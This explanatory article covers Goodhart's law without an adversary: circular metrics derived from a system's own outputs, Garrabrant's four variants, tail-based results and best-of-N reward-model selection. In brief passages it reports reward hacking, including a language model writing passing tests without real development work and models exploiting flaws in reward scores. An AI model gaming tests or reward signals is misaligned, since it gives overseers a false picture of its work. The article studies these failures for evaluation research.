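# Goodhart's law without an adversary: metrics built from one's own current outputs

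## What is a metric built from one's own outputs?

Under Goodhart's law, a measure tends to stop tracking what it stands for once people use it for control or selection. The usual examples involve someone with a reason to game the measure, such as a school that drills its pupils for the exam at the expense of the subject. But the same failure can also happen when nobody games the measure. A person, team or computer model that bases its evaluation criteria on what it already produces can end up with a metric that scores those outputs highly whether or not they are good.

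Suppose a team uses a language model to summarise news articles. A language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict what comes next, which lets it write text. The team wants to know how good the summaries are but has no test for this, so two members read 20 summaries and note what they have in common. Almost all of them have three bullet points, cite a source and keep a calm tone. These seem like good qualities in a summary, so the team turns them into a checklist worth one point per item and marks the same system against it. Of the 20 summaries, 18 have three bullet points, 19 cite a source and all 20 are calm, so the team reports a score of 57 out of 60, or 95%.

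Everybody here acted in good faith, and the 95% is an accurate count. It is decent evidence that the system writes consistently, which may be worth knowing, since a sudden drop to 60% would suggest that something in the software had changed. But it is hardly evidence that the summaries are good. A summary of a drug trial with three bullet points, a link to the trial and no excitable language gets full marks even if it reports a success when the drug failed. A rival system that explains the same trial correctly in one plain paragraph loses a point because it didn't use bullets.

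The *goal*, G, is what the team actually wants, which is summaries that inform the reader. The *proxy* or *metric*, M, is what the team measures in place of the goal, in this case the checklist points. The *current outputs* are what the system already produces when the team writes the metric, here the 20 summaries x₁ to x₂₀. The team chose M by listing what these summaries shared, so the scores M(x₁), …, M(x₂₀) had to come out high, whatever the values of G(x₁), …, G(x₂₀). If the team had fixed M before reading the summaries, the scores could have come out low. A metric is *circular* if its criteria, answer key or judge is derived from the outputs it then scores, which partly guarantees a good score.

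The team lacks an *independent standard*, a source of judgement about the goal whose errors the outputs do not share. For instance, it could give people only the summary and ask them questions about the article, written by someone who had read the article but never seen a summary. Hiring an outsider is not enough by itself, because an editor who learned what a summary looks like from this system's summaries would tend to forgive the same faults. The team never checked its checklist for what *AutoMetrics* (2025), a paper on generating evaluation metrics automatically, calls content validity, which is whether a metric represents the thing it is supposed to measure.

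### Goodhart's sentence and Strathern's

Goodhart's law comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks wanted to control inflation but could not set it directly, so many targeted the quantity of money instead, as Goodhart's encyclopedia entry *Goodhart’s law* (2018) recounts. This depended on a stable statistical relation between the money that people and firms held and their incomes, prices and interest rates. Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, had helped estimate that relation for Britain in 1970, and it looked quite stable. The Bank used his result as one argument for scrapping its direct controls on lending in 1971. The estimated relation broke down within a couple of years, as Goodhart recalls in *Whither Now?* (1997).

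*The demand for money in the United Kingdom*, a Bank of England paper from the time, documents the failure. Hacche fitted equations to data from late 1963 to autumn 1971 and used them to forecast the next ten quarters. For M3, a broad total that includes interest-bearing deposits, the equation forecast too little growth in nine of the ten quarters, and in eight of them the error was more than twice the equation's standard error. The equation for M1, a narrower total, missed by that much only twice. Hacche attributed the failure mainly to the 1971 reform, which led banks to bid against one another for large deposits and so made those deposits more attractive to hold. The banks were trying to win business, not to defeat the Bank's equation.

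At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975, Goodhart turned this experience into a joke: "Any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ..." He had noticed that in most countries the money total that broke down worst was the one the central bank had chosen as its target. In his encyclopedia entry, he adds that central banks had tended to choose whichever total had looked most stable up to then. This suggests a second explanation for the breakdown, which Goodhart does not spell out. A series picked for its steady record probably owes part of that record to luck, and luck does not carry over into the next period, even if every bank and depositor behaves as before. This explanation is less certain for Britain, because Goodhart gives another reason in his memoir for the choice of M3, which is that the Bank could break its movements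 down by the lending behind them.

Most people know Goodhart's law in a shorter version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern put it this way in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), a paper about the audit of British universities. According to McIntyre (2000), she was following a 1996 chapter by Keith Hoskin on the history of accountability.

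Goodhart's sentence describes the breakdown of a regularity, a relation between two quantities, while Strathern's concerns a single measure and leaves out the second quantity. Davies, in *goodhart as epistemologist*, objects that Strathern's shorter version loses the point. A thermostat both measures and targets the temperature of a room, and temperature remains a good measure of what the thermostat controls. A campaign to wipe out smallpox can safely count cases of smallpox. Trouble starts when people target something that they merely believe to be related to the thing they care about, so on Davies's reading the law is about proxies rather than targets as such. Writers on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend, also put it in terms of proxies. LessWrong's *Goodhart's Law*, a reference page on a forum for such writing, describes a proxy that stops being a good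 one under "optimization pressure", and gives the story of a Soviet shoe factory that made tiny shoes because it was graded on the number it produced.

Many statements of the law, like the factory example, involve a judge and someone trying to outwit the judge. *Goodhart’s Law*, a glossary entry for researchers by Parker, Parsons and Azevedo, defines it as the observation that measuring something changes behaviour. Goodhart himself co-wrote *Goodhart’s Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023), which models people who manipulate, at some cost, the features that a prediction model relies on. But only one of the four variants in Scott Garrabrant's widely used taxonomy requires an opponent.

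The checklist is even odder than the other three because nobody ever observed a link between calm summaries in three bullet points and well-informed readers. A measure that "ceases to be" good must once have been good, as the Bank's equation for the demand for money was through the 1960s. The checklist still closely resembles the other cases, though a purist could say that a regularity which never existed cannot collapse. The team fitted the metric to its outputs instead of changing the outputs to fit the metric, as people do in the shoe factory, and M again comes out high for reasons that have nothing to do with G. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025), a paper on using language models to evaluate search systems, lists forms of Goodhart's law among the things that can spoil an evaluation and singles out circularity, which it defines as a feedback loop between the evaluator's assumptions and the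 designers' decisions.

### Criteria, answer key, judge

The team's outputs entered its metric through the choice of criteria. The checklist is a short *rubric*, a written list of criteria that an output either meets or fails. Each item is defensible, but the metric is circular because the team chose the items by looking for features that its 20 summaries had in common. A good summary might also state how certain a finding is, but if none of the 20 did so, the team would not have added that criterion.

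Criteria can also be implicit in a trained model. *Merit or networks?* (2026) examines whether connections and prestige help researchers place papers in better journals after accounting for the quality of the idea. It measures quality with a language model that had learned from the journals in which papers ended up. The model picked the right one of four journal tiers for about 70% of economics papers in a *held-out set* (data kept out of building a model or metric and used afterwards to check it), compared with 25% by chance. The paper nonetheless describes explaining placement by this score as "partly circular", since the score was itself an attempt to predict placement, and it does not treat the score as a measure of intrinsic merit. The score works as a forecast of journal tier, but it is compromised as a neutral measure of whether journals reward merit, because any bias in past placements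 that leaves a trace in the text can pass into the score.

Hacche's ten quarters served as held-out data, and *LLM Olympiad* (2026), a proposal for sealed examinations of language models, would keep a small bank of unreleased questions so that no year's test repeats the last. Fresh data do not always help, however. If the summarising team had set aside another 20 summaries by the same system, those would probably have done well on the checklist too, because they would have shared the system's habits.

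A system's outputs can also enter a metric through the *answer key*, the set of reference answers against which outputs are compared. Writing reference summaries from scratch is slow, so the team might instead ask its annotators to correct the system's own summaries. Whatever the annotators leave unchanged then counts as correct, even if they just missed a mistake. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a different kind of key. It studies AI systems that carry out research, using 100 tasks built from published scientific papers. The system under test receives the state of knowledge and the unresolved problem, while the paper's claims and conclusion stay hidden as the reference. Other people had written that reference for other purposes, so the system's answers had no part in it.

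Seventy of the 100 tasks are open-ended, and for those Fei and colleagues assess the rigour of the work instead of its agreement with the published result. These assessments depend on a *judge model*, a language model that scores the outputs of a model, possibly its own. The judge follows a fixed rubric and can inspect the code, logs and data behind each report. The researchers compared its verdicts with those of human experts on 50 runs. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, it scored 0.75 for individual types of failure, while a language model that read only the transcript in a single pass scored 0.53. This comparison checks the judge against something outside the models, although 50 runs is not many for a list of 45 failure types.

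Without that tie, when the same model writes and marks, its preferences become the standard. *DoGMaTiQ* (2026), a paper on the automatic evaluation of reports, notes that it is increasingly common for one model to do both jobs, and that the overlap may be unintended, for instance because the writer and judge happen to use similar prompts. *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (2026) gives an example of the effect. Each model continued a text and then scored its own continuation by the probability it assigned to the words. A model naturally assigns high probability to its own words, and the paper attributes a substantial share of the resulting advantage to this familiarity rather than to any property of the writing.

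People can build metrics from their own outputs in the same ways when they judge themselves. Dunning, Leuenberger and Sherman (1995) cite a survey in which 94% of college professors said their work was above average, and they trace such inflated views largely to self-serving definitions of success. A professor who lectures well but publishes little can treat teaching as the main part of the job, while a colleague with the opposite record can treat research that way, and each is then the better professor by their own definition. *Idiosyncratic trait definitions* reports five studies that bear on whether the definition or the self-image comes first. When the experimenters led participants to describe themselves more flatteringly, the participants tended to do so by revising their idea of the trait. Vanity is a motive here, which it wasn't for the summarising team, but an organisation can also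 make this mistake without vanity. If a help desk sets its standard for a prompt reply by looking up how long its replies took last year, it will judge those replies to be prompt however long they took.

So far the damage is a misleading report, but it goes further under *training by reward*, in which a scoring rule gives each of a model's outputs a number and the training procedure adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) compares reward models, which supply such scores, with ordinary evaluation metrics, and discusses reward hacking, where a system exploits flaws in the score without learning the intended behaviour. If the summarising team used its checklist as the reward, the system would have little to exploit, since it already scores 95%, and training would work on the remaining 5%. Two of the 20 summaries did not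 have three bullet points, perhaps because their articles needed a longer explanation, and training would teach the system to stop writing summaries like those.

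## Which forms of Goodhart's law need no adversary?

Scott Garrabrant's forum post *Goodhart Taxonomy* (2017) describes four forms of Goodhart's law, three of which can arise when one well-meaning person works alone. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gives each form a small formal model. The models start with a single actor, the regulator, who wants outcomes that score high on a goal G but can only see a metric M, and so accepts whatever scores at or above a chosen threshold on M. An employer who interviews everyone with a test score over 80 is one example. The regulator chooses the metric before putting pressure on it, which is the reverse of how the summarising team got its checklist.

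### Regressional: the metric is the goal plus noise

The *regressional* form occurs whenever the metric measures the goal imperfectly. Real quality and lucky errors both raise a score, so selecting for high scores selects for both. Manheim and Garrabrant write this as M = G + noise, where M is the metric, G is the goal, and the noise is normally distributed.

Suppose G and the noise are independent and normally distributed, each with a mean of 0 and a variance (a measure of spread) of 1. The expected G of an item with score M is then M × Cov(G, M) / Var(M), where the covariance Cov(G, M) measures how much G and M vary together. The covariance is 1, because M is the sum of G and noise that is independent of G, and the variance of M is 1 + 1 = 2. The expected G is therefore M/2. For an item that scores 3, G and the noise each contribute 1.5 on average.

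An item that scores 2 is worth only 1, so the regulator should still take the one that scored 3, even though it overestimates that item's value. Garrabrant calls the regressional form by far the most benign of the four and also the hardest to avoid, since it occurs whenever the proxy and the goal are not exactly the same. In his basketball example, height helps, but the best player when he wrote was 6′3″, and a random seven-footer in his twenties would probably not play as well.

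Garrabrant suggests finding a proxy that correlates more closely with the goal. Anyone who also needs an accurate estimate can correct the score for the luck it probably contains or check it against a second proxy with independent errors. In the example above, the correction halves every score and leaves the ranking unchanged, but sometimes it changes the ranking too. *Embedded Agency* (2019), by Abram Demski and Garrabrant, describes a case where G is standard normal and the metric adds or subtracts 10 with equal odds. A score of 9 then almost certainly belongs to an item worth −1, because the only alternative, an item worth 19, practically never occurs. Similarly, a score of −8 almost certainly belongs to an item worth 2, so someone who knows how the errors work will choose the −8 over the 9. In real problems people rarely know this much, and Demski and Garrabrant warn that the calculation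 is very often intractable as well.

### Extremal: the metric leaves familiar ground

In the *extremal* form, selection pushes the metric to values where nobody has checked its relation to the goal. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record, reached 8′11″ because of a pituitary disorder. He needed leg braces to walk and had little feeling in his legs and feet, so, as Garrabrant points out, he would have struggled to play basketball at all. A scout who had only compared men between 5′6″ and 7′ could not have predicted this.

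Manheim and Garrabrant separate two ways this can happen. Under *model insufficiency*, a single rule connects the metric and the goal everywhere, but the regulator has learned a simplified version that fits only the cases seen so far. Suppose that a summary of x hundred words is worth G = x − x²/10, and that the team has never seen one longer than 100 words. In that range the squared term is at most 0.1, so the team could reasonably ignore it and score summaries by length, M = x. At 100 words, M is 1 and G is 0.9. But G peaks at 500 words and then falls, so at 1,000 words M is 10 and G is 0.

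Under a *change of regime*, a different rule applies beyond some point, so even a perfect description of the observed range fails there. A wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than it was built for. The relation between wind speed and height also changes above the atmospheric boundary layer, the part of the air nearest the ground. Garrabrant adds a geometrical example, which is easiest to picture in two dimensions. M and G correlate, but only points inside a circle around zero are possible. Among a few random points, the one with the highest M will usually have a good G as well. With enough draws, though, the point with the highest M is at the edge of the circle in the direction of M, where G is zero.

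The obvious remedy is to aim for a high M but not the highest. *Embedded Agency* describes an exact version called quantilization. The regulator starts with a pool of options that the metric overrates by at most c on average, then picks at random from the best-scoring fraction f of the pool. Even if all the overrating were in that fraction, it would average at most c/f there. With c = 0.1, a pick from the top 10% is on average at most 1 point worse than its score, while a pick from the top 1% could be on average 10 points worse. Demski and Garrabrant say they don't know where a trustworthy pool would come from or how to estimate c.

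### Causal: pushing on the metric itself

So far the regulator has only chosen among things that already exist. In the *causal* form, it acts to change them. For example, someone who wants to be taller might notice that basketball players are tall and take up basketball, which won't make them taller. Garrabrant's test for telling this form from the others is whether the problem goes away when one selects a case with a high M instead of producing one. It does here, because a person picked from a basketball team is likely to be tall.

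Manheim and Garrabrant describe three places where the regulator can intervene:

- A *shared cause* affects both the metric and the goal. Two school tests may correlate partly because both reward general test-taking skill. If a teacher drills that skill, scores may rise on both, but the skill now explains less of the difference between pupils, and one test predicts the other less well than before. The pupils aren't necessarily worse off. The damage is to anyone who goes on using one test to judge the other.
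- An *intermediary* is a link in the chain from the goal to the metric. Suppose that well-informed readers tend to come back to a news site and that returning readers raise its visit count. If the site starts sending daily reminders, people return whether or not they learned anything, and the count no longer reflects how well informed they are.
- *Metric manipulation* sets M directly, as when a teacher changes the grades.

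Coding agents, AI systems that write and run software, are a more recent example. Careful programmers write tests for their code, so tests are a sign of good code. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) observes that a language model told to add tests can write passing tests without the development effort that normally goes with them.

Manheim and Garrabrant point out that the causal form can occur without the confusion about cause and effect that these regulators seem to have, and without any uncertainty. A planner could have a perfectly accurate map of wind speeds and build windmills wherever it shows the most wind. Enough windmills in one area slow the wind, so acting on the map makes it wrong.

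Garrabrant recommends choosing between existing cases where possible, and otherwise checking that the proxy causes the goal before trying to change the proxy. *Surrogate Metric Evaluation is a Causal Inference Problem*, a conference talk on AI metrics, similarly objects that analysts often check only whether a proxy correlates with the goal. Correlation alone doesn't show whether the goal will keep improving as people optimize the proxy harder.

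### Where the adversary comes in

The *adversarial* form needs another party with goals of its own. Once aspiring professionals know that scouts select for height, some of them may lie about theirs. Manheim and Garrabrant also include the "cobra effect", named after a story, possibly a legend, that British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the reward. Garrabrant suggests little defense against the adversarial form beyond keeping the metric secret. Whether a case is adversarial or causal depends on who acts. When a teacher changes grades, it is metric manipulation, a causal case, if the teacher is the regulator, but it is adversarial if the school set the goal and the teacher works around it.

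Garrabrant says the adversarial form is the main mechanism behind the original Goodhart's law, and *Embedded Agency* adds that it is what people usually have in mind. This only loosely fits British monetary policy in the 1970s. According to Hacche, the Bank of England's own reform set off the breakdown. That looks at least as much like the causal form, because the Bank's action changed the relation it had measured. The banks do count as adversaries under the 2018 paper's broad definition, which includes any agent whose different goals cause the collapse. Manheim and Garrabrant concede in a footnote that their categories don't match what Goodhart and others originally discussed.

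A forum reply, *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, objects that "adversarial" covers too much to be useful, and that the regressional form isn't Goodhart's law. If a seven-footer is on average a better basketball player than someone of 6′3″, height is no more imperfect a measure at the top of its range than it was before. The worked numbers support this, since the expected G is half of M at a score of 3 just as it is at 0.3, and no regularity has collapsed. The reply would reserve the name for failures beyond the unavoidable error of an imperfect measure. It concedes that people are often surprised by how far two closely correlated quantities diverge among the very highest scores.

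The objection is right about choosing items, because with this kind of noise it is never a mistake to take the higher score. It is weaker when someone must report how good the chosen items are, since reporting 3 for something worth 1.5 misleads readers whatever the error is called. Real cases are also awkward to classify. In *A few thoughts on using the Goodhart Taxonomy*, a reader classified one example as adversarial, then causal, then regressional, then adversarial again, and finally asked whether anyone wanted to argue for extremal.

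If noise alone does no harm, something else must cause the harm in the familiar factory stories. *Constructing Goodhart*, another forum essay, attributes it to trade-offs. In a nail factory whose managers count nails, extra machines raise the count without changing the size of the nails, so the count is a good guide to how many machines to buy. A smaller mould also raises the count, but it shrinks the nails. If the mould were absurdly large to begin with, shrinking it would improve both the count and the nails, but a working factory has usually made such improvements already, so getting more of one thing then means getting less of another.

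A comment under the essay gives a numerical example. Suppose the true value is x + y, the factory can reach any combination with x² + y² ≤ 2, and its managers see only x. Starting from x = y = 0, they can raise x without lowering y, so the total rises. The total is highest at x = y = 1, where it is 2. If the managers start there and keep raising x, y has to fall. When x reaches its maximum of about 1.41, y is 0 and the total has dropped to 1.41.

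### Drifting towards a proxy

Unlike the managers, who decided to maximise something, people also slide towards a proxy without deciding to. Many travellers say they would like more legroom and fewer delays, but booking sites sort flights by price, and most people take the cheapest. Airlines then have a reason to charge separately for everything they can, but travellers had already switched from seeking a decent journey to seeking a low price before the airlines did anything.

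Or suppose that a mentor snaps her fingers whenever her student says something helpful, to avoid interrupting him. The student may soon catch himself trying to earn snaps when he should be thinking about the problem. The snap draws his attention because it is the quickest signal available, even though he never chose it as a target. Groups do the same more slowly. Conference organisers who ask attendees how much they enjoyed themselves and how many people they met will tend to plan the next event around enjoyment and introductions, even if the point of the conference was to work out what is true.

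*A Model of Goodhart's Law* (2024) separates the mechanism of a failure from the way it comes about, and uses the term "naive Goodhart" for cases without an adversary, where honest attempts to optimise the proxy have unintended consequences. In *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks*, Manheim thinks the non-adversarial forms are particularly important for preventing AI accidents in the short term.

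### Harmless, useless or harmful

The damage honest selection can do depends largely on the gap between proxy and goal, ξ = M − G, and on how often that gap is very large. A distribution's *tail* describes how quickly extreme values become rare. In a normal distribution, which has light tails, fewer than one in a hundred of the values at least four standard deviations above the mean reach five. In a heavy-tailed distribution, extreme values become rare more slowly. In a power law, for example, doubling the size of the gap always reduces its frequency by the same factor, however large the gap already is.

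*When is Goodhart catastrophic*, a 2023 post by Drake Thomas and Thomas Kwa, explains how the result of hard selection depends on the tails of the goal and of the gap between score and goal. When both have light tails, a very high score most likely comes from a fair amount of each, so hard selection still finds good items. With heavy tails, it most likely comes from an enormous value of just one. If the gap has the heavier tail, the high score is nearly all error.

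El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) worked through several combinations in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. The table shows what happens to the goal as the regulator accepts a smaller and smaller top share of the scores.

| Goal G | Gap ξ | Effect of ever harder selection |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal, independent of G | G keeps rising |
| Evenly spread from 0 to 1 | Exponential, independent of G | G rises, then stays level |
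| Evenly spread from 0 to 1 | Power law, independent of G | G rises, then falls back to the average of unselected items |
| Power law | Power law with a thinner tail, independent of G | M remains an excellent guide to G |
| No lower limit | Power law, with the heaviest tail for the worst items | G falls without limit |

El-Mhamdi and Hoang call the law *weak* when further selection is useless and *strong* when it does harm. In the power-law case, M and G become negatively correlated among the top scorers. A poor item needs a larger error than a good one to pass the threshold, and under a power law, the larger the required error, the further the item tends to overshoot the threshold. The highest scores therefore tend to belong to the worse items.

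This can start even under weak selection. If the goal is bounded and the gap follows a power law, El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that a correlation of 0.9 between M and G is enough to safely select only about the top half of the items. Selecting the top 14% requires a correlation of 0.99, and selecting the top 1% requires 0.99995. These figures depend heavily on the assumptions. When El-Mhamdi and Hoang also gave the goal a heavy tail, though a thinner one than the gap's, a strong effect appeared only at about the top one in four million.

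El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a recommender system whose user comes to prefer whatever the system has already shown. The metric for choosing among recommendation algorithms represented the user's underlying taste correctly but underestimated how quickly the user would get hooked. Over 100,000 candidate algorithms, the metric and the goal correlated at 0.8. The algorithm that scored highest on the metric got 61,099 on it but 986 on the goal, while another candidate would have scored 56,539 on the goal. Nobody in the simulation games the metric, although El-Mhamdi and Hoang say that such a simple model is not compelling evidence about practice.

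Most of these results assume that the size of the gap has nothing to do with the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped that assumption. They also added a *benign* form, in which M and G become uncorrelated among the selected items but G still goes to its maximum. One of their lemmas proves that G keeps rising under three conditions:

- the goal and the gap are jointly normal;
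- both average zero;
- the goal varies more than the gap does.

Let a be the variance of G, b the variance of ξ and c their covariance. When the regulator keeps only items above a high threshold m, their average G is approximately m(a + c)/(a + b + 2c), so the average goal value keeps rising in proportion to the threshold.

With a = 2, b = 1 and c = 0, two-thirds of a high score comes from G. With a = b = 1 and c = 0, a borderline case that the lemma leaves out, the fraction is one-half, as in the basketball-style example. The condition on the variances ensures that the fraction is positive. If a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, the errors are large and tend to favour bad items. The fraction is then −1/4, so G falls by a quarter of a point for every extra point of M. All the tails here are light. In this last case M correlates negatively with G from the start, so nobody would knowingly pick it as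 a proxy, but a team that never compares its metric with the goal could pick it by mistake.

Another of their results is an exception to the rule that heavier tails are worse. They let the goal, G, follow an exponential distribution, which cannot go below zero, and made the largest gaps tend to occur where G was smallest. Harder selection then reduced G to zero, and did so faster when the gap had a lighter tail.

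Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved similar theorems for independent errors: selection is harmless when the errors have light tails and useless when they have heavy ones. They then examined two reward models and found scores consistent with light tails. This is reassuring only if the errors are independent of quality, and Kwa and colleagues say that independence seems to fail in practice. A comment under the 2023 post gives an example of how selection can fail without independence. Items' true worth follows a standard normal distribution, and the metric adds independent normal noise with a variance of 4. Expected worth then rises without limit as the score rises, and an item that scores 10 is worth 2 on average. Removing the noise from every item whose true worth lies outside the range from −1 to 1 makes the metric more accurate, but the highest scores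 then go almost entirely to middling items with lucky errors, and the average worth of the selected items gets no higher than about 1.

In the latest test on real models, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026, *Whether or Where?*) studied best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N answers and a reward model picks the one to return. With 64 answers, the winner comes from the top 1% of scores about half the time, so a fault confined to that 1% can spoil the results without showing up in an average. They proved that, for a bounded goal, quality keeps improving with N if the errors are normally distributed, levels off if they follow the somewhat heavier-tailed Laplace distribution, and returns to its starting level if they are heavy-tailed. If the errors are normally distributed but largest for the worst answers, selection can end up doing worse than a random pick.

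Gui and colleagues then looked at 65 pairings of a task with a reward model, using questions whose answers a program could check. In 59 of them, the top-scoring eighth of answers was correct at least as often as the whole pool. The six exceptions all involved the same set of programming problems. For three of those six reward models, any selection by score lowered accuracy. With one, InternLM2-7B, the best-scoring of 32 programs was correct 17 percentage points less often than a program picked at random.

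Another of the three was a 7-billion-parameter Starling model, apparently the same one whose scores had looked light-tailed to Kwa and colleagues. A light tail in the scores therefore gives little protection, and Gui and colleagues found that the spread of the top scores predicted trouble poorly. How often the reward model ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one was a better predictor, about as good as their own measure of the tail. These reward models may have been bad at scoring code across the whole range, rather than especially bad at the top.

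## Why does such a metric score the current outputs highly whatever their quality?

The summarising team chose its metric to suit 20 existing summaries. That choice alone can give those summaries a high score before anyone optimises anything.

Suppose a summary can have any of 200 features, such as bullet points, a quotation or a question in the headline, and that none of them makes it better or worse. A random 100 of these features are system A's habits. Each habit appears in 80% of A's summaries, and each of the other features appears in 20%. System B is exactly as good as A and also has 100 habits, drawn at random independently of A's. A team reads 20 of A's summaries, counts how often each feature appears and makes a checklist of the ten most common.

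All ten features on the checklist will almost certainly be habits, because a habit appears in 16 of the 20 summaries on average, while any other feature appears in 4 on average and has less than a one-in-a-billion chance of reaching 18. But they will also be the habits that happened to appear most often in this batch. Among 100 habits, about one will appear in all 20 summaries, about six in 19 and about fourteen in 18. The checklist includes the one, the six and three of the fourteen, so its features appear on average in (1 × 20 + 6 × 19 + 3 × 18) / 10 = 18.8 of the 20 summaries, and the team reports a score of 94%.

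If the team then collects fresh summaries from A, the ten features are still A's habits, but luck no longer raises the score, so it is 80%. Each of the ten features has a 50% chance of being one of B's habits, so B's average score is 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 20% = 50%.

The checklist therefore flatters A by 44 points compared with an equally good system that had no part in it. Of these, 14 points are the *sampling share*, the part of the inflation that disappears on fresh outputs from the same system. The other 30 points are the *system-specific share*, which remains on fresh outputs and shows only against another system or an independent standard. Reading more summaries reduces the sampling share but does nothing about the rest:

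| Summaries read | Score on those summaries | Score on fresh summaries from A | Average score of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 80% | 50% |
| 20 | 94% | 80% | 50% |
| 200 | 85% | 80% | 50% |

With only five summaries, about 33 habits appear in all of them, so the team can fill its checklist with features that A seems never to miss. With 200, the reported score is close to what A will get next month, and the team may take this stability as a sign that the metric is sound. A careful team that holds out some of A's summaries will see the score drop from 94% to 80% and conclude that it has removed the bias, but the score it reports will still be 30 points too high.

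Comparing A with a rival system reveals those 30 points only if the rival has different habits. If B had learned to write from A's summaries and shared 90% of its habits, B would score 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 20% = 74%, and the checklist would look nearly fair. A single unrelated rival gives only a rough estimate, because its score depends on how many of the ten features happen to be its habits and would usually fall between 40% and 60%.

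Statisticians call the sampling share *overfitting*, which means fitting a model to chance patterns in one set of data. *Description, prediction and causation*, a work on methods for studying child development, describes a simulation with 100 cases and 51 unrelated random variables. A model that used 50 of the variables to predict the last one appeared to explain 60% of its variation, although the true figure was zero. A model with only the four best predictors still appeared to explain 18%, with a very small p-value (the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no real relation).

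### A score that would have been high either way

How much a piece of evidence should change someone's mind depends on its *likelihood ratio*, the probability of seeing it if a claim is true divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. The new odds on the claim are the old odds times this ratio. Suppose the team thinks A is equally likely to be good or poor, and that a good system would pass a reader quiz 90% of the time and a poor one 30% of the time. A pass then has a likelihood ratio of 3, so it moves the odds that A is good from 1:1 to 3:1, which raises the probability from 50% to 75%.

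The checklist would have given A about 94% whether A was good or poor, so the score's likelihood ratio is 1. Multiplying odds by 1 doesn't change them, and the team should be exactly as unsure about A's quality after seeing the score as before.

Some of the features that people notice when they build real checklists do matter, but this helps surprisingly little. Suppose 20 of the 200 features are perfect signs of quality, so that all of them are habits of a good system and none are habits of a poor one, while the other 180 are irrelevant as before. A good system then has about 110 habits and a poor one about 90. If the team builds a checklist from 20 summaries in the same way, the good system scores about 94.4% and the poor one about 93.6%. Chance alone moves either score by a point or two, which is more than the gap between them. None of the features that matter are habits of the poor system,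 but the team never finds this out, because it fills the ten places on the checklist with other things that the system does often. If the team had written down the 20 real signs of quality in advance, the good system would have scored 80% and the poor one 20%.

The procedure gives the current outputs no chance to fail. *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues, 2009) describes a geometrical example in which failure is impossible. If three points on a sheet of paper are not all on one line, and each is coloured red or blue, a straight line can always separate the colours. The same holds for four points in three dimensions and, in general, for n points in n − 1 dimensions. A researcher who has 100 recordings of brain activity, each made up of 100 measurements, can therefore always find a flat boundary that divides them perfectly into any two groups, so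 perfect separation is no evidence that the groups differ.

### What optimising such a metric does

All ten features on A's checklist are already habits of A, so a change of habits can only lower its score. When a feature goes from 80% of summaries to 20%, the score falls by 6 points, so a version of A that has dropped k of the ten habits scores 80 − 6k. In effect, the checklist measures how closely a system resembles A as it was when the team read its summaries.

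Suppose an engineer rewrites A so that it explains each finding in connected prose. Readers understand the new summaries much better, but four of the ten habits are gone, so the score falls to 56%. Another engineer makes a change that keeps A's style the same but causes it to misreport one trial in five, and the score stays at 80%. A team that judges changes by whether they lower the score will reject the first change and accept the second.

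The team could also raise its score by generating 20 summaries of each article and publishing the one with the most features. If the features appear independently of one another, a summary has all ten with a probability of 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, so at least one of the 20 will have all ten about 90% of the time. The team's score will approach 100%, but its readers will be no better informed, because the features have nothing to do with quality.

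This kind of selection wastes effort but does no direct harm unless a feature gets in the way of something useful, as the three bullet points do in an article that needs a longer explanation.

### Is this Goodhart's law?

Of the four variants of Goodhart's law, the regressional form, in which selecting for a high score also selects for lucky errors, is the closest to this case, though none describes someone choosing a metric to suit the outputs. It fits if the criteria are treated as the items being selected. The team scores each of the 200 features by how often it appeared in A's 20 summaries and keeps the ten highest. Each score depends on how common the feature is across all systems, how far A's habits depart from that, and the luck of the batch. In the example, every feature has an average frequency of 50% across systems, A's habits add or subtract 30 points, and luck typically moves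 a feature by about 9 points either way. Keeping the top ten selects for features that both A's habits and luck have raised, so their average frequency in the batch is 50 + 30 + 14 = 94%.

On this reading, both parts of the inflation are *regression to the mean*, the tendency of extreme measurements to be less extreme the next time. Fresh summaries from A remove the luck, and replacing A with an unrelated system removes the habits as well. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* (Makin and Orban de Xivry, 2019) describes a similar artefact in the study of nerve cells. Researchers find that an intervention has no overall effect on how often the cells fire, so they split the cells into groups by their activity before the intervention. The quiet cells now seem to have become more active and the busy ones less so. Some cells were in the quiet group only because the first measurement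 caught them at a low moment, and their activity would have risen without any intervention.

The standard regressional model fits the checklist example imperfectly. In the model, a higher score still means a better item on average, but in the checklist a feature that appears in all 20 summaries is no better as a criterion than one that appears in two. The model still applies if the goal is taken to contribute nothing to the score. The forum critic of Garrabrant's taxonomy thinks regression isn't Goodhart's law at all, and that view would exclude the checklist too. Measuring again also helps less here. It normally exposes lucky errors, but a second measurement of the same system repeats most of the error.

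In *The Evaluation Trap*, Kalaitzidis (2026) gives a different reason for separating circularity from Goodhart's law. He argues that under Goodhart's law a proxy fails to track a stable target, whereas in a circular evaluation the target itself moves. Researchers treat success on a test as evidence of an ability, build systems that succeed on the test, and gradually come to understand the ability as whatever the test detects. Kalaitzidis compares this to the philosopher Ian Hacking's "looping effect", in which a classification helps create what it describes.

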